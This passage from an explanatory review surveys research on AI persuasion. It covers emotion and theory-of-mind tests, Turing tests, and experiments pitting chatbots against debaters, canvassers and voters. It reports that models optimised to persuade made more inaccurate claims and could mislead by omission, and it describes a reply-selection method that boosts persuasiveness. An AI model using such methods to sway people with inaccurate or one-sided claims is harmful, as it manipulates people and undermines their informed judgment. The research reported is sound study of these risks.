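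In a study of empathy, raters compared ChatGPT-3.5's answers to patients' questions in an online medical forum with doctors' answers, and gave ChatGPT higher marks for both quality and empathy. This is closer to real life than a multiple-choice test, because the model had to write its own answers. But doctors may write less warmly to a stranger online than they would speak to a patient in person. The empathy ratings also measured how empathetic an answer seemed, not whether it helped the patient or changed what she did.

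### Theory of mind and altered questions

Knowing what someone believes, including what she is wrong about, helps you influence her. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind, and they often test it with a story about a false belief. In one such story, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves it to the fridge. Where will Anna look when she comes back? The answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know that Ben moved the chocolate.

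Language models had done well enough on false-belief stories that Schlegel and colleagues, when planning their study, expected them to beat people on emotion tests too. But many textbooks and articles include variants of these stories, so a model could learn that the answer is always the place where the object was first hidden.

Researchers can check for this by altering the story. If Ben phones Anna to tell her about the fridge, she will look there. If the drawer is made of glass, she can see that it is empty. A model that still answers "the drawer" is matching the familiar story without keeping track of what Anna knows. Researchers can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names or the order of the sentences. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the wording.

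If AI abilities are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, a model's answer to the glass drawer question, right or wrong, would not settle how well it understands people. A test of whether a model can deceive a bank clerk should therefore involve a similar deception rather than a question about Anna's chocolate.

False-belief stories have one clear answer, but people's motives are often less obvious. In the Strange Stories test, people read about a character who says something that isn't literally true, perhaps to be kind or sarcastic, and explain why. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) combines this test with the idea of a Turing test. Both people and AI models judged human answers to the stories alongside answers from GPT-4 and, in a later series, GPT-5. This design measures how human an explanation seems rather than whether it is correct, and someone who understands a white lie may still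 explain it badly.

Some tests of theory of mind have doubtful validity even for people. In one popular test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Hendel and Brysbaert cite a review which found that only 37% of 1,461 articles using this test mentioned any evidence that it was valid. A model's high score on such a test would be hard to interpret.

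### Turing tests

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The test is more demanding than a questionnaire in one respect, because the model has to respond to whatever the judge writes.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked for five minutes with either a person or a chatbot. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. When the judges explained their decisions, they relied more on their partner's style and social manner than on traditional signs of intelligence.

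Jones and Bergen then ran a harder version, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in May 2026. The judge talks to two hidden partners at the same time, a person and a machine, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. A machine that seemed exactly as human as the person would be picked as the human half the time. Judges picked the models at least as often as they picked the real people, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. This was the first such finding with Turing's method.

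The models needed the right instructions. Jones explained that, with suitable prompts, advanced models can match the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" of humans. Fallibility matters because people may suspect a partner who knows everything. The result therefore shows how human a model can seem when someone tells it how to behave, but it is weaker evidence of how human it would seem without those instructions.

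Judges' expectations also affect the result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finland. The model wrote fluent Finnish, but the paper attributes its success largely to judges underestimating what a language model could reproduce. The result also depended on the prompt and on how many signs of expertise the human participants had in common. If judges learn what models can do, the same model may fail a later test. Fraud that depends on victims' ignorance has a similar weakness, although a swindler can look for new victims.

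Group conversation is harder to imitate, because each speaker has to keep track of who is talking to whom and know when to say nothing. For *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write imaginary online discussions between several users. Participants who tried to tell these from real discussions picked out the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's discussions were harder to spot than GPT-4o's, and the length of a discussion made no significant difference.

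So people could detect the imitations, but not reliably. The task was also easier for the models than joining a group would be, because each model wrote every part and no real person interrupted it, ignored it or changed the subject. A model that can write a convincing family quarrel might still struggle to take part in a live conversation.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a Turing test that includes several AIs and several people, partly because the classic version covers only a small part of natural conversation. The classic version covers even less of the ability to influence people, since a judge may think she is talking to a person and still disagree with what she reads.

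### From test scores to influence

Schlegel and colleagues regard sound reasoning about emotions as a prerequisite for an AI that people would find emotionally intelligent. The test results are good evidence that models can learn a great deal from text about what hurts people's pride or frightens them, even without a body or a childhood.

A written test of social knowledge leaves out much of what someone needs to use it. In one of the stories that Schlegel and colleagues used, a woman called Rachel goes to a concert, where her heart beats faster and she wishes the moment would last forever. Real people rarely provide such details. Someone may type "fine" when she is furious, and the persuader has to notice. The persuader then has to find the right words, rather than choose from four or five options, and try something else if they go badly.

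People, too, can know what to do and fail to do it. A man may know that he should let his grieving sister talk, and still interrupt her with advice. But psychologists can check whether people who do well on a test also do well in real life. They can't apply the result to AI models, because a correlation among people depends on how people differ from one another. For example, children who grow up with more books may gain both a larger vocabulary and more practice at understanding characters, which would make the two abilities correlate. Language models differ in size, training text and the answers their developers rewarded, and these differences may not produce the same correlations.

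The test of managing one's own feelings is part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test. In *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, people's scores on the whole test have a correlation of 0.35 with their ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but their scores on this part have a correlation of −0.03. Reasoning ability doesn't seem to help people manage their own feelings, yet the six AI models did better on this part than on any other. A model can learn from books that an irritated employee should think about the praise he got from a client, even though, as far as anyone knows, the model has no irritation of its own to control.

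Better reasoning also didn't raise the models' scores on every test. ChatGPT-o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems before answering, did better than ChatGPT-4 on four of the five tests, but on the test of dealing with other people's feelings it scored 74% against ChatGPT-4's 82%. That gap may mean little, because the test has only 20 questions and the models differed by less than two on average. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model's social skill will improve at the same rate as its mathematical ability.

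These tests measure abilities that a persuader might need: knowing what people feel, working out what they believe, sounding kind or seeming human. Unlike the persuasion experiments, they don't measure whether the other person changes her mind.

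## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders in text

In the most demanding comparison so far, AI models out-persuaded elite debaters and professional fundraisers in written conversations. Earlier experiments gave closer results, and a review of research up to May 2025 found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The results differ partly because researchers tested different models against different people, and partly because some let the AI write much more than others did.

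### Ordinary people, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations. They first reported the results in June 2026 and published a revision with some different figures on 9 November. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy questions. The researchers told the AI models to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

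The table shows AI's lead over each group of people.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from a recruitment website | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who got through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters of world-championship standard | 4.6 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 elite debaters who had practised against the AI | 4.1 points |
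| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 5.9 points |

The experts could research their issues in advance. They had good reasons to try hard, since they could win cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

Skill did make people more persuasive. The AI's effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. It led laypeople by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6, so the laypeople's effect was about 6 points and the debaters' about 9. The canvassers had typically held some 10,000 conversations, but their effect was only 6.9 points. Canvassers usually work face to face, so much of what they know may not help them in a text chat.

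The researchers estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed by only 0.7 points. No individual did better than the AI. Each elite debater had only about 18 conversations, too few to rank them precisely. But if a few of them had been 10 points more persuasive than the rest, the estimated spread should have been much larger.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead over uncoached debaters was 4.6 points, or 6.0 counting only the AI models in those debaters' own experiment, so coaching may have closed as much as a third of the gap. Some of the improvement may have come from having done the task before.

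In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI beat them by 6.0 points. This result depends on the persuaders' own descriptions of their approach, but it doesn't suggest that people lost because they chose the wrong one.

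### Slowing the AI down

The AI had the advantage of writing much faster. It sent an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to send 54 words. The chat website also slowed people down, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment:

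1. They chose average limits of 51 words and 92 seconds per message, based on how the elite debaters had written in the first experiment.
2. They held back each of the AI's messages for a random time, averaging 92 seconds.
3. They told the model how long its messages should be. Models followed this instruction only loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length every day to bring the overall average back towards the limit.
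4. They randomly assigned some people to the slowed-down AI, and compared its effect with those of the ordinary AI and the coached debaters.

The formula for the daily correction was:

requested length = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the AI's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose 40% of the conversations are over and the AI has averaged 60 words. The formula gives (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45, so the researchers would ask for 45 words from then on.

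The slowed-down AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the ordinary AI's, and the coached debaters' effect was 4.1 points smaller, so the slowed-down AI and the debaters were about equally persuasive.

The AI's lead over the best humans therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. But even when limited to human speed and length, it was as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against it. If the ordinary AI's effect was about 14 points, the slowed-down version's was roughly 10. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI is too socially clumsy to persuade anyone.

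Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the test can't show which matters more. Testing an AI that sends long messages after long delays would help to separate them. The limits may also have hurt the AI in ways unrelated to throughput, for instance if models are worse at writing short messages. Outside an experiment, though, an AI doesn't have to wait 92 seconds before it replies.

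### Counting claims

Longer messages have room for more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these extra facts explain the AI's lead. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "The NHS employs more than a million people" would count as a claim, while "we should all care about nurses" would not. Software picked out the claims and searched the web to check them.

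The ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the AI's lead over people shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. When they included the slowed-down AI, people led by 1.4 points, which could also be due to chance.

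People's ratings of their conversation partners fit the same explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. They also rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human, although it persuaded them less, so seeming human evidently wasn't what made the AI persuasive.

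These results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers didn't randomly assign persuaders to make more or fewer claims, so those who made many may also have known more or tried harder. Slowing the AI also reduced its claims and words, so that test can't separate the effects of the three. The 89% figure describes group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual conversations. Still, when the researchers analysed claims and words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which suggests that length alone isn't the explanation. Experiments that randomly vary an AI's strategy give better evidence about causes.

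If the number of claims does matter, it isn't clear why. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims. This last possibility comes closest to manipulation, because people would be responding to the number of claims when they should be reasoning about the claims themselves.

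Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about equally strongly, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

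### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers used only Claude Opus 4.6, their best-performing model, and told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Conversations typically lasted ten minutes.

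People who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more of their £1 bonus to the charity than the control group did, while those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors also gave larger amounts.

The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect is wide, from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The evidence that the AI did better is much firmer, because the interval for the difference is 11.3 to 18.1 points.

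Claim density may not explain this result. In the earlier petition experiments, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers chose facts about the effect of each donation instead. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But they rated it higher on every question about donation techniques too, so they may have rated it highly because it had convinced them.

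The experiment involved one charity, one model and very little money. People may also be more willing to give away a bonus they have just received than their savings.

### Five to ten months later

In the follow-up survey, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The effect of their conversations with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of those with human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, with a confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.4.

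The researchers didn't register this follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom in how they analysed it than in the original experiments. But it counts against the suspicion that people only pretended to agree to please the researchers, since such an effect would probably not last for months.

In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A short-lived effect is enough for someone who wants a donation or a password during the conversation, but it is much less useful to someone who wants a vote months later, unless further conversations with the AI renew it. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether they would.

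### Strangers and volunteers

The targets had volunteered through the paid-survey website Prolific, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation might react differently. Many targets took part more than once, but the AI's lead held in their first session. It also held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. In the first two experiments, more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with the AI, but the AI still led when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about those who had left.

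The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or family doctor can draw on years of trust, so the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to them. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might also do better than debaters and canvassers. The conversations were in text, so they don't show whether people would have an advantage in speech, on video or in person.

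### Closer results in other experiments

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the winter of 2023–24 in which the AI had much less room to write. The researchers had 900 Americans debate a human or GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side, and they gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

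Participants who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81% higher odds of finishing with a higher level of agreement with their opponent than participants who debated a human without them. If 50 out of 100 people would have reached a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 64 would have reached it after debating GPT-4. When GPT-4 lacked the personal details, the odds were 22% higher than with a human, but the confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 may have had no advantage.

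Personalisation may have made GPT-4 more persuasive in this experiment, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 with personal details was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them, with a *p*-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (2026) reports that this figure came from a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

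Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. If throughput matters as much as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, this was a serious handicap. The debate format made persuasion harder too, because participants had to argue for their own side. Their views tended to move further towards that side in every group except the one debating GPT-4 with access to their personal details.

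Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times out of four. Those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they were debating a person. They may have found it easier to give way to a machine, or the quality of the arguments may have led them to guess that their opponent was an AI.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; Philipp Schoenegger was first author of the original version), each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded.

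| The persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose that answer with Claude | Quiz takers who chose it with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, so some of those who chose the wrong answer would have done so without any persuasion. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did.

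Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the last one. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

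People may therefore lose trust faster in an AI than in a person after catching either one being wrong. But knowledgeable quiz takers were more likely to catch a persuader being wrong and may also have been harder to persuade, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of catching an error. False claims are also easier to notice in a quiz than in a political conversation, because the quiz taker sometimes knows the answer.

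Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Liu and colleagues found a statistical link between Claude's success and its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same link and didn't find it, since their AI models used fewer such words than people did and still persuaded more effectively.

Writing more words didn't guarantee a clear lead either. In a second study, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3, which wrote about 51 words per question. Quiz takers followed it 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for humans on the same kinds of question, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek had a significant lead when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude because the human results came from the earlier study, not from people randomly assigned at the same time.

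An AI has also done about as well as experienced debaters in formal debates. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the language model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each anonymous debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the human debaters for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for originality, use of evidence and how convincing it was.

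The raters judged a debate between two other parties and were not argued with directly, but their own views tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether that was the AI or a human. The result shows that the model could keep up an argument over six turns against experienced opponents. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would respond to one reluctant person's doubts.

### Why the results differ

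| Experiment | AI | Human persuaders | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ordinary people | Ten-minute debate, with one or two sentences per stage from the AI | No clear difference without personal details |
| Liu and colleagues, first study | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary people with bonuses | Short chat about each quiz question | AI ahead by 7.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues, second study | DeepSeek v3 | The same people | Short chat about each quiz question | No clear overall difference |
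| Belluzzo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Experienced debaters | Six-turn debate | About even |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Ordinary people and experts | Conversation of about 14 minutes | AI ahead by 4.1 to 8.2 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues found a consistent lead for the AI even though they used much stronger human persuaders than Salvi and colleagues did. Stronger opponents should have made the lead smaller, so the quality of the opponents can't explain why it was so consistent.

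Better models and longer messages are more likely explanations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best, so the choice of model seems to matter even when the task is the same. The slowed-down AI shows that restricting a model's messages can remove 4 points of its effect. But these experiments don't show how much of the difference between 2024 and 2026 comes from each, because newer models also had more room to write. Separating the two would require testing GPT-4 and a current model in the same experiment, with the same length limits.

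*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of AI. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the AI's average lead would be 0.6 points, and the upper limit would be a lead of about 3.

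That average covers very different experiments. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. Five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. About three quarters of the variation in the results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The review includes Salvi and colleagues' experiment and the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper, but its search for studies ended in May 2025, before Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiment.

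Old models and short messages don't fully explain the results, however. Nearly half of the participants came from one study of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model. Neither the model nor the format made a significant difference on its own.

Hölbling and colleagues also analysed model, format and topic together, and found that AI did much worse in single messages than in conversations, which fits the later results. But GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may have fitted chance patterns. Seven studies are too few to show which features of an experiment give AI an advantage, and their average is a poor guide to how a 2026 model would do in a long conversation.

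## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

An AI might persuade people by sensing what they care about and making them feel understood, or by knowing a lot about the subject. The contests between AI and human persuaders can't fully separate these explanations, although they suggest that the number of factual claims matters. Other experiments change one factor at a time, such as what information the AI has about the person or which strategy its instructions recommend. In short political conversations, facts have usually changed more minds than personal or moral appeals. But facts don't make every model more persuasive, and they seem less useful for getting people to act.

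### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 British adults. *Science* published the final version in December 2025. In each conversation, a participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The model's instructions recommended one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random.

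Some participants read a 200-word message from an AI instead of talking with it. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than its messages, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Part of that advantage may come from the AI answering a person's doubts, which takes some social skill, but a conversation also has room for more arguments.

The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

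| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Software that picks the most promising reply, with open models | 2.3 points |
| The same software, with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
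| Personal information about the target | 0.4 points |

More computing power reliably made models more persuasive when the researchers refined them all in the same way, but it had no reliable effect among commercial models, which their developers had refined in different ways. The later version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the earlier one, though the two were probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably far larger. Developers can therefore change a model's persuasiveness considerably without making it bigger.

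The software that picked replies worked like this:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's view would change.
2. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The predictor scored them, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score.

This method, which learns from people's reactions, raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on their persuasiveness.

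Extra factual claims don't seem to explain all of this gain. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The predictor led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would add about a third of a point, but they gained 2.3 points. The rate may not apply to individual replies, but the predictor may also have learned to favor arguments people find convincing, which is a social skill even if a machine learns it from statistics.

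### Personal details, stories and listening

Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving models a participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They also trained some models and predictors on details such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than a point to persuasion. They should have helped much more if persuasion depended mainly on reading people.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and it found no clear benefit from interaction. The result on interaction conflicts with the British experiments, in which conversation was much more persuasive than a written message.

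Tailoring can only help if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message, and Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether they do. A chatbot also learns about its target from what she writes, so giving it her personal details beforehand may add little. If so, the small benefit of personal details is weak evidence about whether the AI adapts to people as it talks.

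Several of the eight strategies depend on social skill. In storytelling, the persuader makes the case through a narrative. In moral reframing, she presents a policy in terms of values the target already holds, such as telling a patriot that wind farms make the country less dependent on foreign gas. In deep canvassing, she asks about the target's experiences, listens without judging and shares her own.

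Telling models to use facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points. Telling them only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, and models that used moral reframing or deep canvassing did significantly worse than that.

A defender of the claim that social awkwardness limits AI persuasion could say that the AI failed at the very strategies that depend on personal connection. Field experiments cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' paper on human experts found that professional canvassers changed people's attitudes for months through long personal conversations. An AI also has no childhood or family to tell honest stories about.

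However, human persuaders in the later text experiments were no more persuasive with stories, values or listening than with facts. These strategies may work poorly in short written chats, whoever uses them. Instructions to tell stories or listen also leave less room for facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well the AI carries out each strategy.

Listening may contribute less to persuasion than people assume, even between humans. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the field experiment described in *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), adding high-quality, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* explains that listening can improve the connection between two people without making either more likely to change their mind. It suggests that what the persuader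 says, particularly in personal stories, may matter more. A chatbot that listens badly might therefore be almost as able to influence political opinions, though its users might like it less.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. People usually care more about their choice of candidate than about a single policy.

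More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the chatbot backing Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes.

Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. For each candidate, the table compares people who talked with a chatbot supporting that candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival.

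| Country | Candidate | Increase in people intending to vote for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These figures add together the effects of two chatbots that pushed people in opposite directions. People who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot became only 5 points more likely to choose him than they were before the conversation. The figures also reflect what people said they would do, rather than how they voted.

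In Canada, the researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Intentions to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after people talked to the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot, but by only 2.5 points after they talked to the version that avoided facts. Avoiding facts made no significant difference to intentions to vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate. In Poland, removing personalisation also made no significant difference to voting intentions. Voting intention is a crude measure, because someone can warm to a candidate without switching to him, so these experiments may have missed smaller effects.

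Bailey and Torres describe AI's influence on voters as durable. In the British policy experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, though much less remained after the longer interval in the contests with human experts.

### When instructions to use facts backfire

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether the advice to use facts holds for newer models. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models. The conversations were about a $15 minimum wage in the United States and lower college fees for immigrants living there illegally.

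Some models received only an instruction to persuade. Others received the instructions that had worked best in the British experiments, which were to use facts. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of people on the AI's side in November.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
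| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The differences for Claude, Gemini and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. GPT-5's effect fell by nearly half. Its predecessor, GPT-4.1, had also become less persuasive in August, when its effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. So a strategy that helped older models on average can weaken a newer one.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had an AI read samples of the conversations and suggest ten strategies that might explain the differences. Another AI then rated all 4,790 conversations for each strategy. People changed their views more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as phoning a representative. GPT-5 did this most when it had no instructions about facts. People changed their views less when the chatbot rebutted them. How often it cited sources and numbers made no clear difference.

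These ratings are weak evidence about what persuades people. A chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person already agrees with it, and argue harder with someone who keeps disagreeing. But the experiment shows that the same instructions can have opposite effects on different models, so facts can't be the only thing that makes AI persuasive.

General ability also did not predict which model would be most persuasive. Claude generally persuaded the most people and Grok 4 the fewest, although xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. This fits the idea that an AI can have strong intellectual ability without being equally persuasive, though Grok 4 still changed many minds.

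All the models tested in August also outperformed a campaign video about college fees. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used software with web access to check 466,769 claims from their conversations. The software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

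The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. It would also make about four times as many claims as the average version, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than the reason the AI persuades people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

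Chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing candidates in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, according to Nature Asia (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge, even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

An article on AIhub concludes that the models persuade by making many claims rather than by skilled psychological manipulation. But it also quotes David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, as saying that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A chatbot could give a voter ten true facts in favour of a policy and leave out the one that would change her mind. If manipulation is a form of trickery, this could be manipulative, and it would take very little charm.

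A rapid stream of claims might also leave people no time to think of objections. Opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, but in the experiments with human experts, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the humans did. This is modest evidence against the explanation.

### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and many still changed their views. This counts against the claim that people will notice something is wrong with an awkward machine and stop trusting it.

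Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed people the same messages with and without a label identifying them as AI-generated. The label didn't reduce the messages' persuasive effect, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

A warning that an AI is biased can reduce its persuasiveness more than a label identifying it as an AI, because the warning gives people a reason to doubt what it says. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation. It persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased.

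### From opinions to actions

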